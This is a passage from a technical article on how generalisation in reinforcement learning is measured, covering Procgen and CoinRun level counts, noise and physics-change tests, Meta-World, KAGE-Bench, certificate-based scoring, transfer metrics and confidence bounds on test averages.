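| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, test | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
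| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Nature-CNN's gap between training and test scores shrank from about 33 points with 100 training levels to less than 2 with 16,000. Roughly a third of that reduction came from a lower training score, so the change in the gap overstates how much the agent improved on new levels. The number of levels needed depends on the network as well as the game. IMPALA-CNN had about the same gap with 4,000 levels as Nature-CNN had with 16,000, and it solved more of the test levels.

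The agents trained on fewer levels played each level far more often. In their announcement of CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues give an average episode length of 100 steps, so each agent played about 2.56 million episodes. That averages 25,600 episodes per level for an agent trained on 100 levels, and 160 for one trained on 16,000.

Cobbe and colleagues then tried several forms of regularisation with 500 training levels. Penalising large weights (L2 regularisation) reduced the gap noticeably, and randomly switching off parts of the network during training (dropout) reduced it by less. Covering random patches of the screen with coloured rectangles improved test scores, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. Making the agent's actions more random during training helped more than any of these, but those agents learned more slowly and so were trained for 512 million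 steps. Combining three of the methods was only slightly better than using one, which may mean that they address much the same problem.

The same paper reports that two other games, both of which require memory, need more training levels. In RandomMazes, the agent observes only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it. With 16,000 training mazes, it solved 99 percent of those mazes but 87 percent of new ones, and the gap closed only at about 128,000. In CoinRun-Platforms, which scatters several coins over a larger level, the average training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 15.2 with 409,600. The gap between training and test scores had practically vanished by 25,600 levels, but the test score kept rising with more levels, from 12.2 to 15.2.

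Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels in each Procgen game. The agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels. Past a certain point, training scores in many of the games rose as the set grew. This is unusual because in supervised learning, a larger training set is normally harder to fit.

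They attribute this to an implicit curriculum: a larger set contains more easy levels, where the agent learns skills that it can use on the hard ones. Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They picked one difficult level in each of eight games and trained a PPO agent on that level alone. In 200 million steps, the agents earned no reward, so they had nothing to learn from.

Because such sweeps take a lot of computation, Cobbe and colleagues recommend, for routine use, training on 500 levels, or 200 in the easy version of the games, and testing on the full distribution. They chose 500 because it is near the point where generalisation begins to take effect. A separate protocol for measuring sample efficiency uses the full distribution for both training and testing. They also warn that some games show a small gap between training and test performance only because the agent does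 badly on both.

The fixed-sequence experiment used the easy version of the games and set no limit on the number of levels, but any failure sent the agent back to the first one. An agent that passes each level nine times out of ten would reach the twentieth level in only about 14 percent of its episodes, but would play the first level in all of them. Experimenters who report the number of levels available therefore also need to report how often the agent played each one.

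### Procgen in 2025 and 2026

The Procgen protocol has changed little since the 2018 to 2020 results above, and researchers still use it to compare methods. In the code, two settings define the split: the number of levels and the starting level. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes the usual values for the easy games, which are 200 levels starting from level 0 for training and unlimited levels starting from level 200 for testing. This keeps the training and test levels separate. A test on the full distribution could include a training level, but there are so many possible levels that the difference is negligible.

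PPO still overfits under these conditions. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports significant differences between PPO's training and test scores in all 16 games. However, the size of the gap is difficult to recover because the paper follows the common practice of dividing every training score by PPO's mean training score in the same game, and every test score by PPO's mean test score. PPO then gets 1 on both, so the gap is zero however much it overfitted. Scores scaled in this way can rank methods on new levels, but calculating T − H requires the raw returns or a single scale for both.

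*Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein et al., 2025) shows why it is useful to measure scores on both training and new levels. IMPALA-CNN produces a set of grids that record where on the screen each visual feature appears, then unrolls them into one long list of numbers. Impoola instead replaces each grid with its average. In the easy games, the two networks scored similarly on the 200 training levels but Impoola did better on new ones, so comparing only training scores would have missed most of the benefit. In the hard games, Impoola did better on both.

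*Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, changed the image size. Procgen normally gives the agent 64 by 64 pixels, and the paper's version, Procgen-HD, can draw the same scene in finer detail. Training and test scores share a scale where 1 is the best possible score and 0 is roughly what an agent can get without using the screen. With 200 easy levels, most agents reached about 0.9 in training. The best test score was 0.674, from a wide Impoola network at 112 by 112 pixels, while the best for IMPALA-CNN was 0.527.

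For the wide Impoola network, the gap between training and test scores narrowed from about 0.3 at 48 by 48 pixels to 0.23 at 112 by 112. Most of the change came from better test scores, since training scores had little room to rise. Games with small or distant objects, such as Dodgeball and StarPilot, improved most. Some apparent overfitting in Procgen may therefore come from images too coarse to show important details. For the hard games, the paper gives the number of training levels as 500 in one place and 1,000 in another, so those gaps are hard to compare with other results.

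### Test scores without a gap

Some recent studies measure performance on new instances without reporting a training score. In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) trained PPO agents to play Super Mario Bros. on 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 50,000 generated levels and tested them on 1,000 others. They rewarded one kind of agent only for getting through the level, a second also for killing enemies, and a third also for collecting coins and power-ups.

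| Training levels | Runner, levels won | Killer, levels won | Collector, levels won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1% | 22.2% | 20.2% |
| 1,000 | 46.2% | 54.0% | 53.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.0% | 82.3% | 75.1% |
| 50,000 | 64.8% | 68.0% | 85.5% |

Training on more levels clearly helped up to 10,000 levels. Beyond that, the runner hardly improved, the collector kept improving, and the killer got worse. All the agents trained for the same number of steps, so those with 50,000 levels practised each level less. Arimura and colleagues suggest that fighting enemies is riskier and may take more practice to learn.

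The percentages overstate how reliably the agent wins, because it gets ten attempts at each test level and one success counts as a win. An agent with a 10 percent chance of winning each attempt would win about 65 percent of levels under this rule, close to the runner's best result. Arimura and colleagues also kept only test levels with more than ten coins and more than ten enemies, and they describe no such filter for training. If the training levels were unfiltered, the test is strictly out-of-task. Without training scores, there is also no way to tell whether an agent lost on new levels because it had memorised the old ones or because it was not very good at the game.

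*Building2Building* applies the same kind of test to the heating and cooling of buildings instead of games. It uses a detailed energy simulator to generate 6,000 buildings, 1,000 of each of six types, and reserves a tenth of them for testing, balanced by location. The agent controls the temperature of the supplied air and equipment such as fans. In the experiment closest to a within-task test, all the buildings are single-zone houses that differ in features such as insulation, and the agent has to hold a constant temperature through 90 days of winter.

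The researchers trained three kinds of agent with PPO, each for 4 million steps. A general agent moved to a new training house after every episode. A second general agent did the same but also received five facts about each house, including its floor area and year of construction. For comparison, they trained a separate specialist on each of the 100 test houses. They scored each agent by dividing its return by that of a conventional controller. Returns are negative because they are penalties, so a lower score is better, and a score below 1 means the agent outperformed the controller.

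The specialists did best by a wide margin, and the agent that received facts about the house came second. Both general agents usually kept the temperature near the target but failed badly in a few houses, and a median score would not reveal those failures.

Comparing a general agent with a specialist shows how far the general agent falls short of what is achievable in each house. This shortfall is not the generalisation gap defined by Zhang and colleagues' formula, which requires the general agents' scores on their own training houses. The paper does not report those scores. Part of the shortfall could be overfitting, but part could come from using one policy for many different houses, or from too little training.

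The step budget makes the last possibility a serious one. An episode lasts 25,920 steps, so 4 million steps are about 154 episodes. If that total covers all 16 parallel simulators, a general agent trained in at most about 160 of the 900 available houses, usually for one winter each, while a specialist trained for the equivalent of about 154 winters in one house.

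## How is performance on a changed task measured?

The out-of-task gap is a policy's held-out score on the original task, H, minus its score on the changed task, C. The hard parts are choosing an informative change and working out how high C could have been.

### Wider starts and noisy observations

Zhang and colleagues tested their Thrower agents in two ways. In one test, they scaled the starting state by a factor of up to 100. In the other, they kept the original starting states and added zero-mean random noise, only at test time, to every number the agent observes. The simulator behaves as it did in training, but the agent reads slightly wrong values from it.

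The table shows the strongest version of each test. H appears twice because each test had its own unaltered condition.

| Training seeds | H | C, starts × 100 | Gap | H | C, noise variance 0.2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −101.09 | −110.31 | 9.2 | −99.1 | −114.8 | 15.7 |
| 2 | −74.59 | −84.84 | 10.3 | −74.4 | −100.0 | 25.6 |
| 5 | −52.77 | −64.51 | 11.7 | −52.3 | −106.3 | 54.0 |
| 10 | −53.67 | −70.66 | 17.0 | −52.7 | −103.0 | 50.3 |
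| 100 | −49.68 | −58.85 | 9.2 | −49.8 | −93.7 | 43.9 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that generalisation improves significantly with more training seeds. That is true of C, but not of the gap. On Thrower, scaling the starts by 100 lowers the score by 9.2 points whether agents have one training seed or a hundred. The agents with a hundred seeds scored about 51 points higher than the one-seed agents both before and after the change. The extra seeds made them better at Thrower, and the improvement carried over to the wider starts, but it did not reduce the loss caused by the change.

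The tables have no error bars, so it is hard to say whether the larger gap at ten seeds is meaningful or whether the two 9.2s match by coincidence. The two columns for H should agree, so the differences between them give a rough measure of the noise. They differ by 2.0 points for one seed and by less than 1 point for the rest. If both columns come from the same trained policies, these differences reflect only random variation between test episodes, and separate training runs probably differ by more.

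Under noise, the agents trained on a hundred seeds lost nearly three times as many points as those trained on one. Their lead over the one-seed agents shrank from 49.3 points to 21.1, and the agents trained on five seeds ended up below those trained on two. A weak policy has fewer points to lose, so the larger drop is not necessarily evidence that training on more seeds makes an agent fragile. The same paper's results on Acrobot from screen images show this most clearly. Noise with a variance of only 0.002 brought every agent down to about −200, which was a fall of 71 points for the one-seed agents and 117 for the hundred-seed agents. The size of each drop therefore mostly reflected how good the agent had been without noise.

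An obvious correction is to ask what share of its skill an agent keeps, counting from the random floor F:

share kept = (C − F) / (H − F)

Zhang and colleagues do not report a floor F for Thrower, so their published results cannot show which agents are more robust to noise. If F were −120, the one-seed agents would keep 25 percent of their skill under noise and the hundred-seed agents 37 percent. If F were −200, the one-seed agents would keep 84 percent and the hundred-seed agents 71 percent.

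Some of the loss may also be unavoidable. A policy that reacts only to the current observation cannot average out the noise, so even the best such policy would probably score lower than before. Training an agent with noisy observations would show how much lower, as the separately trained agents did for Amidar, but the paper reports no such agent. The noise also has no common scale across tasks. On Cartpole, a variance of 0.002 means a typical error of about 0.045 in each number, which is almost as large as the furthest any of them starts from zero. The variance on Thrower was a hundred times larger.

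The Thrower results support the claim that within-task generalisation can improve without out-of-task generalisation also improving. More seeds improved performance on new instances of the original task by about 50 points but did not reduce the loss from either change.

### Ranges for training and ranges for testing

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a standard protocol for changes in physics. They used six simulations: four classic control problems, including the cart and pole, and two walking robots. Each one has three versions. In the Deterministic version, the physical parameters stay at their defaults. In the Random version, every episode draws each parameter from an interval around its default. In the Extreme version, the draws come from two further intervals, one on either side of the Random one. These are the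 values for Hopper, a robot with one leg:

| Parameter | Deterministic | Random | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.40 to 0.60, or 0.90 to 1.10 |
| Torso density | 1,000 | 750 to 1,250 | 500 to 750, or 1,250 to 1,500 |
| Joint friction | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.2 to 0.5, or 1.1 to 1.4 |

In an Extreme episode, all the parameters lie outside their Random ranges. This makes the test demanding, but a failure does not show which parameter caused it. Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on the defaults would struggle in the Random version and fail in the Extreme one.

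They trained agents on each version for 15,000 episodes and tested them on each version for 1,000, which gives nine combinations of training and test versions. They tuned settings such as the learning rate for performance on the version the agent had trained on, so the changed task did not influence the tuning.

"Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" measures performance by the percentage of episodes in which the agent reaches a fixed goal, rather than by return. For example, Hopper has to walk 20 metres, and the cart has to keep its pole up for at least 195 of 200 steps. The paper uses a goal that stays the same across parameter settings because a change in physics can also change the reward. A heavier torso takes more energy to move, so a robot could walk just as far and still earn a lower return.

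Three scores summarise the results:

- *Default* is the success rate of an agent trained and tested on the Deterministic version.
- *Interpolation* is the success rate of an agent trained and tested on the Random version.
- *Extrapolation* is the geometric mean of three success rates: trained on Deterministic and tested on Random, trained on Deterministic and tested on Extreme, and trained on Random and tested on Extreme.

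Interpolation corresponds to H for an agent trained on the Random version, since the test draws are new but come from the training distribution. Extrapolation is harder to interpret because it is a geometric mean, the cube root of the product of three success rates, so one low rate pulls it down sharply. Rates of 90, 40 and 10 percent give 33, whereas their ordinary average is 47, and a single zero makes the score zero. The score also combines results from two policies, one trained on the Deterministic version and one on Random. On Pendulum, PPO with a feed-forward network never succeeded in the Deterministic version, and its Extrapolation score was 0. When trained on Random, it succeeded in 32 percent of episodes in that version, but we cannot tell from the Extrapolation score how well this second policy did on the Extreme version. Subtracting Extrapolation from Interpolation therefore does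 not give an out-of-task gap. Calculating that gap requires the separate success rate of agents trained on Random and tested on Extreme.

Packer and colleagues compared two plain algorithms, PPO and A2C (another online method), with two schemes designed for generalisation. EPOpt tries to make a policy robust by training it, after an initial period, only on the worst tenth of its episodes. RL² tries to make a policy adaptable. It uses a network with a memory that lasts from one episode to the next, so that the agent can work out the physics of its present environment. Averaged over the six simulations, the success rates were:

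| Algorithm | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
| RL² with PPO | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

The paper's main conclusion is that the plain algorithms generalise better than the specialised ones. The table supports this for three of the four specialised combinations. The exception is EPOpt with PPO, which beat plain PPO on all three scores, although plain A2C still had the best Extrapolation score. Its advantage over plain PPO came from the three simulations with continuous actions, and it did worse than plain PPO on the other three.

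The specialised schemes mostly failed at training rather than at generalisation. EPOpt with A2C rarely learned even the default task, and RL² was hard to train. RL² with PPO lost less than a point between Default and Extrapolation, but its average Default score was only 22 percent, so the small drop is little evidence of robustness. The comparison shows that these schemes were a poor choice for 15,000 episodes of training. It is weaker evidence about how well their policies would have generalised if training had worked.

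Averages over simulations also hide large differences between them. A2C solved the cart and pole in every Default and Interpolation test and scored 94 on Extrapolation, while PPO's score on Hopper fell from 86 on Default to 40 on Interpolation and 10 on Extrapolation. On Mountain Car, several algorithms did better on Extrapolation than on Interpolation. Packer and colleagues suspected that the Extreme version contained many easy settings, and they plotted the rewards of agents trained on the defaults against the parameters. These agents did best where the push was strong, because a strong push gets the car up the hill quickly. The task was easier there, even though the parameters were further from the training values. Training and testing agents on the Extreme version would measure how hard it is. This is one of the nine combinations, but none of the three summary scores uses it.

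### New goals and new tasks

*Meta-World* (2019) introduced a benchmark of 50 simulated manipulation tasks that changes what the robot has to do, not just the friction. The tasks were designed to be diverse but to share enough structure that learning some helps with others. The paper contrasts them with Atari games, which differ so much in appearance, controls and objectives that training one agent on several games has often made it worse at them.

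Meta-World supports both kinds of test in the same simulator. In a within-task test, the agent learns one manipulation task with some goal positions and is tested on new positions from the same range. In an out-of-task test, it learns some of the 50 tasks and is tested on tasks that were left out. Comparing the same agent's scores on both tests shows whether it fails on a new task because the task is new, or whether it already had trouble when only the goal had moved.

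The left-out tasks are out-of-task even if the 50 tasks are considered part of a wider family of manipulation tasks, because people designed the tasks and no generator draws them at random from a declared distribution. An average over a few left-out tasks therefore describes performance on those tasks but does not estimate performance over manipulation in general, whereas an average over held-out CoinRun levels estimates performance over all CoinRun levels.

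Even the 50 tasks have changed. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the benchmark has gone through numerous undocumented changes since its introduction, which make it hard to compare algorithms fairly. The revised version is meant to make past results fully reproducible, and it gives users more control over which tasks go into a set. H and C have to come from the same version of the benchmark, or part of the out-of-task gap between them may come from the software.

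*Building2Building* criticises Meta-World+ and similar suites for varying too little, often only the physical parameters or the position of a target. Its benchmark separately tests four kinds of change: the reward, the building's dynamics, the set of controls and the type of building. For example, an agent may train with control over air flow alone, which takes 5 numbers per step, and then have to set the air temperature as well, which takes 10. Or it may train in shops and be tested in small offices.

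Changes like these don't fit the contextual Markov decision process, in which all instances share their states and actions. An ordinary network with 5 outputs cannot be tested on a task that needs 10. *Building2Building* therefore describes each building as a graph of rooms and equipment, and uses a network that reads and controls each part separately. One such policy, trained on four types of building for a million steps, beat the conventional controller in some of 20 unseen buildings. These buildings were all of types included in training, so the result does not show whether the policy generalises to a new type.

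In the reward test, the reward may or may not include a penalty for energy use, and none of the agent's listed observations reveal which applies. The test therefore violates the principle of unchanged optimality, and a low zero-shot score would not be evidence of poor generalisation. The test makes sense if the agent gets some description of the new reward or is allowed to keep learning.

### Changing only the picture

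Zhang and colleagues' noise test changed what the agent observes but not the task. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark on this idea. The agent plays a simple platform game, running to the right and jumping over uneven ground, and observes only the screen image. The benchmark has 34 pairs of configurations, each with one for training and one for testing. The two configurations in a pair have the same physics and reward and differ only in chosen visual features, such as the background or the lighting. Most pairs change a single parameter, though one changes both the shape and the colour of the character.

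The paper gives a formal argument for why this isolates the cause of a failure. Let s be the true state of the game, o the image and ξ the visual configuration. The game draws an image according to O_ξ(o | s), and the policy picks an action according to π(a | o). Averaging over the images that a state can produce gives the chance of each action in each state:

π_ξ(a | s) = Σ over o of π(a | o) × O_ξ(o | s)

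(The paper uses an integral in place of the sum.) For a policy without memory, playing from images under ξ gives the same distribution of states and actions as playing π_ξ directly from the true states. Changing the background is therefore equivalent to changing the policy while the game stays the same. If the score falls, it must be because the agent acts differently in the same states.

For their main results, Cherepanov and colleagues trained PPO agents on single images for 25 million steps, with ten runs per pair. An episode lasts 500 steps and counts as a success if the agent travels at least 490 units along the course, where a perfect run covers about 500.

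| What changes | Pairs | Success, training look | Success, changed look | Distance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The character | 5 | 76% | 60% | 2% |
| Background | 10 | 90% | 42% | 31% |
| Distracting figures | 6 | 81% | 56% | 4% |
| Light effects | 3 | 82% | 16% | 21% |
| Image filters | 9 | 83% | 11% | 12% |
| Colour of the ground | 1 | 86% | 32% | 4% |

Distance and success rate can lead to different conclusions about the same agents. When the ground changed from cyan to red, agents still covered 96 percent of their usual distance, but their success rate fell from 86 to 32 percent. Average distance alone would not have shown this drop. However, the success rate here counts an agent that stops a few steps short as a complete failure. A fall in either measure also does not show whether an agent has lost its skill or kept it but is pursuing the wrong goal.

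A policy that ignores the screen and always presses right and jump together succeeds in 59 percent of episodes. Four of the six groups of changes pushed the trained agents' success rates well below that. But the blind policy's return is about −5,000, because it jumps at all 500 steps and loses 10 points each time, while the trained agents mostly lost a few hundred points or less in their training configurations. Cherepanov and colleagues report return beside success because success alone would make the blind policy look competent.

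Differences within a group can be larger than those between groups. When agents trained on a black background were tested on purple, lime and indigo backgrounds, their success rate fell from 90 percent to 1 percent. For agents trained on red, green and blue backgrounds, it fell only from 80 to 65 percent on the same three new colours. For agents trained with three photographs as backgrounds, a new photograph made no measurable difference. The out-of-task gap thus depends heavily on whether the background varied at all during training, and the average for backgrounds depends on which ten pairs the benchmark includes. Cherepanov and colleagues picked all the pairs after a pilot study with the same kind of PPO agent, and they warn against treating the order of the groups as a universal ranking.

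The gap is less clear-cut than the formal argument suggests, because identical physics does not guarantee that an equally good policy exists. One test adds seven shapes that look exactly like the character, and an agent that gets a single image may be unable to tell which of them it controls. Extreme contrast may also erase details that the agent needs. In both cases, the image itself may contain too little information, whereas the formal argument attributes the failure to the step from image to action.

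Second, each score in the table is the best value that configuration reached on that measure in repeated tests during training. The best result on the training look and the best on the changed look may therefore come from different points in training, and so from different policies. Choosing the best test result also overstates the agent's performance, since nobody deploying it could choose that way. Cherepanov and colleagues wanted to know whether a gap could be closed at all, and using the best values is reasonable for that purpose. A success rate that falls to 1 percent even under this rule is strong evidence of a real failure, but a small gap is weaker evidence of robustness.

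Adding randomly coloured rectangles to the training images improved results on seven of the eight hardest pairs, and success among the seven lookalikes rose from 6 to 34 percent. On the pair with the red ground, however, success fell from 32 to 4 percent, although the same agents succeeded every time in training. Agents trained on randomly cropped and resized images never learned the game, probably because timing jumps depends on the character's position on the screen. They succeeded about 1 percent of the time in training, so the gap between their training and test results could not have been large.

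### Scoring progress on a family of tasks

All these tests score the outcome of each episode, so an agent that fails every episode gets zero whether it nearly reached the goal or drove straight into a wall. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal, 2026) proposes scoring each step instead.

One method applies to families of tasks that change by a fixed rule. In one example, a car has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, and each new task moves the starting point, the goal or both by the same distance in the same direction. The agent trains on the first five tasks and is tested on the next fifteen, so it has to extrapolate beyond the training range.

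The score comes from a *certificate*, a function that assigns a number to every state in every task. It works roughly like a countdown to the goal, and it has to meet four conditions on a set of demonstrations:

- It is zero or higher at every safe state.
- It falls by more than some fixed amount ε at every step until the goal.
- It is lower in each task than in the one before.
- It is negative at every unsafe state, such as a collision.

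The first two conditions guarantee that a demonstration reaches its goal. If the value starts at 10 and falls by more than 0.5 at each step without going below zero, the car must arrive within 20 steps. The fourth condition ensures that the car does not hit anything on the way.

Subramanian and colleagues train a neural network to act as the certificate. A planner supplies successful and failed trajectories for the training tasks, and the network learns values that break the conditions as little as possible. The researchers then run each agent on the unseen tasks and measure the percentage of states at which it breaks a condition. After a collision, every remaining step counts as a violation.

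The paper compares this percentage with the number of unseen tasks each agent solved, for a range of algorithms in simulations of a car and two robot arms. Agents with fewer violations generally solved more tasks. Tasks with obstacles were much harder than those without, and in some runs agents violated the conditions at over 90 percent of states. The paper describes the correlation as strong but gives no coefficient, so the evidence is the pattern in its charts.

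Some of that pattern follows from the scoring rule. An agent that crashes early fails the task and also accumulates violations for the rest of the episode, so it necessarily does badly on both measures. The results without obstacles are more informative because the certificate can't depend on collisions there.

A more fundamental problem is that the certificate must generalise too. The guarantee covers demonstrations that meet the conditions exactly, whereas the test applies a learned approximation to tasks for which it had no demonstrations. If an agent breaks a condition on one of these tasks, the fault may lie with the agent or with the approximation. The test might also count a good route as a violation because it differs from the planner's, for example by passing an obstacle on the other side. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs good demonstrations, which may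 not exist for complex environments.

For these reasons, the certificate seems more useful as a supplement to the success rate than as a replacement. It can identify the step at which an agent stopped making progress, and it can distinguish between agents whose success rates are all zero. It doesn't give an out-of-task gap, but subtracting the percentage of violations on held-out instances of the training tasks from the percentage on the new tasks could give something similar.

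### When the agent may keep learning

Most of the scores so far are zero-shot, but the distinction between zero-shot performance and adaptation is not always clear. RL² keeps its weights fixed during testing, yet Packer and colleagues gave it two episodes in each environment and scored the second, so that it could use what it remembered from the first. The certificate study included MAML, which trains a network so that a few further updates will adapt it to a new task, but the listed settings allow no such updates. MAML's results there, good or bad, are therefore weak evidence of how well it adapts when used as designed. Meta-World's held-out tasks are meant for methods of this kind, which learn from some experience of the new task before they are scored.

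An older literature on *transfer learning* measures what happens when training continues on the changed task. Its standard survey is Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*. The experimenter trains one agent on the original task and then on the changed one, trains a second agent on the changed task from scratch, and compares their learning curves. Three common measures are:

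- *Jumpstart*: how much better the first agent is at the very start of training on the changed task.
- *Final performance*: how much better it is once both agents have stopped improving.
- *Time to threshold*: how many fewer steps it needs on the changed task to reach a chosen score.

The invented cart-and-pole agent from earlier averaged 450 steps on new seeds and 300 with a longer pole, an out-of-task gap of 150. If an untrained agent averages 20 with the longer pole, the jumpstart is 300 − 20 = 280. Both measures use the zero-shot score of 300, but the gap compares it with the agent's score before the change, while the jumpstart compares it with an untrained agent's score on the changed task. Both can therefore be large at once, as they are here, where the agent loses a third of its performance but still does far better than an untrained agent.

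The other two measures, time to threshold and final performance, depend on further training. Suppose the threshold is an average score of 400, which the experienced agent reaches after 20,000 further steps and the beginner after 100,000, and both level off at 490. The experienced agent reaches the threshold 80,000 steps sooner, but the difference in final performance is zero. If the threshold were 250, the experienced agent would already have passed it before any further training. A zero-shot test would not show how quickly an agent improves or where it levels off. An agent could score badly at first and recover within a few episodes, or score well at first and then level off below the beginner because behaviour it learned earlier interferes.

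The comparison also depends on whether steps spent on the original task count. If the experienced agent had spent 150,000 steps on that task, it would have needed 170,000 in total to reach 400 on the new one, and the beginner would have been faster. The saving is real only if the agent already existed or someone needed it for the original task anyway. Whether or not those steps count, time to threshold measures how quickly a method learns as well as how much carries over. Two methods could produce policies with identical scores on both tasks and still have different times to threshold because one generally learns in fewer steps.

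## Why measure generalisation apart from sample complexity?

In supervised learning, the size of the training set and the length of training are separate choices. A network can go through the same 1,000 photographs once or 500 times. To find out how much data a method needs to generalise, researchers train it on sets of different sizes, let it finish learning each time, and compare the scores on the same test set.

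An online agent generates new data with every step. If one agent trains for a million steps and another for ten million, the second gets ten times as much data but also ten times as many updates, and as its policy improves it reaches states that the first never visits. If the first agent then does worse on new instances, it may have seen too little data to generalise from, or it may not have finished learning. François-Lavet, Rabusseau and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Overfitting and Asymptotic Bias in Batch Reinforcement Learning with Partial Observability* that an online method's score depends jointly on how well it explores, how well it generalises and how efficient its gradient steps are.

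### Learning from a fixed batch

Some earlier work avoided the problem by not letting the agent collect its own data. The statistician Susan Murphy wrote *A Generalization Error for Q-Learning* (2005) with clinical trials in mind. In these trials, researchers choose a patient's next treatment at random from several options each time the patient relapses. This produces a fixed set of n patient histories, each with only a few decisions. Researchers can't try a new policy on the same patients, and they have no simulator.

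She defines the generalisation error of a learned policy as the average return of the best possible policy minus the average return of the learned one. Because the number of histories, n, is fixed during learning, she can ask how many a method needs to reach a given error. In her bounds, the number needed grows exponentially with the number of decisions. With two treatments and four decisions there are 16 possible sequences of treatments, so a trial of 1,000 patients has about 62 patients for each. With 20 decisions there are over a million sequences, so most would have no patients.

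Her error is measured from the best possible return, whereas the within-task gap is measured from the training score. A policy that fails everywhere therefore has a gap of zero but a very large error. Calculating the error also requires knowing the best policy's return, which Zhang and colleagues say is infeasible in many environments.

François-Lavet and colleagues split a similar shortfall into two parts:

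best return − return after learning from dataset D = (best return − return after learning from unlimited data) + (return after learning from unlimited data − return after learning from D)

They call the first part asymptotic bias and the second overfitting, and they average over many datasets. To measure the trade-off, they generated small random environments with five hidden states, in which the agent's observation identifies the true state only half the time. Each dataset contained between 2 and 5,000 episodes of 100 random actions. From each dataset they computed the policy that would be optimal if the frequencies in the data were the true probabilities, which ruled out stopping training early as a reason for a policy to do worse. Policies that used only the latest observation did best with few episodes, while policies that used the last two or three did better with more.

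Their second experiment came closer to online learning. An agent ran the energy storage of a house with solar panels, deciding every hour whether to turn electricity into hydrogen, turn hydrogen back into electricity, or do neither. It trained on a year of consumption and solar production. To reduce the variety of the data without shortening the year, they divided each season into as many as 16 blocks of days and repeated one block to fill the season. At the extreme, the year contained only about 23 different days. Agents that considered a long history now did worse on an unseen year than agents that considered a short one, although they had done better with the full data and the number of steps in a pass through the data stayed about the same. The experimenters also reduced the variety of the separate year they used to select the best network, so poorer selection may explain part of the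 drop in performance.

### Capping the seeds instead

Training on a fixed batch of data rules out the methods that most of the field uses, such as PPO, because they need fresh data from their current policy. Zhang and colleagues present a way around this, which is to limit the number of training seeds but let the agent collect as many episodes from them as it needs. The number of seeds then corresponds to the size of a training set, and the number of steps is a separate quantity, like the number of passes through that set.

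The paper concludes that the method "decouples evaluation of generalization from sample complexity for online methods". It makes this claim in one sentence and does not test it separately, but a hypothetical example illustrates the reasoning. Suppose one method masters 100 training seeds in a million steps and another takes ten million. If both train until they stop improving, their scores on new seeds can be equal despite the tenfold difference in sample complexity. Scoring both after a million steps would make the slower method look worse at generalising.

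Zhang and colleagues fixed the length of training in advance rather than letting every agent train until it stopped improving. They used 10,000 episodes for Cartpole and for Acrobot with six state variables, and 100,000 episodes for Acrobot from screen images. For Thrower, the main text gives 10 million steps and the appendix 100 million frames. Their results therefore show the effect of varying the number of seeds at one length of training.

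Even with decoupling, the gap can vary with training length, as it did for the one-seed agents in the five-box version of Thrower. The method separates the two things an experimenter controls, but the outcome can still depend on both. An experimenter who wants a result that doesn't depend on training length has to show the scores at several lengths.

### How far to trust 100 test instances

Test instances raise the question of sample size in its simplest form. Suppose an experimenter freezes a policy and runs it on n instances drawn independently from the task, and all possible returns lie within a range of width c. Wang and colleagues give a standard bound for this case. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average return differs from the policy's expected return by no more than

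c × √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

For 100 test instances and 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05 and the calculation is

√( ln 40 / 200 ) = √( 3.689 / 200 ) ≈ 0.136

So the average could be off by up to 13.6 percent of the range. If the score is a success rate measured at 70 percent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 56 to 84 percent. On the cart and pole, where an episode lasts up to 500 steps, the margin is 68 steps. With 10,000 test episodes, as in the CoinRun experiments, the margin falls to 1.4 percent of the range.

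This is a worst case, because the bound uses only the range. If a policy earns nearly the same return on every instance, its average will be far more accurate than that. The margin also covers only the choice of test instances for one policy, not the differences between training runs, so experimenters repeat the training as well.

The formula does not include the number of training steps, so a policy trained for a billion steps needs as many test instances as one trained for a thousand.

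The same formula does not apply to the average over the training instances, because training selected the policy for doing well on those instances. Requiring the bound to hold for all k candidate policies at once corrects for this selection and replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(2k/δ). If an experimenter picks the best of 1,000 policies by their scores on the same 100 instances, the margin grows from 0.136 to 0.23. A neural network with 65,600 weights of 32 bits each can represent up to 2^(2.1 million) policies, which makes the margin about 85 times the entire range, so the bound guarantees nothing. A held-out set gives a usable estimate because it played no part in selecting the policy.

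### What counts as one sample

Besides selection, training has the problem that the data changes as the policy learns. The reward function stays the same, but the episodes depend on the policy, so an experimenter who counts episodes is counting draws from a distribution that changes with every update. In supervised learning, trying a different predictor changes the loss but not the examples.

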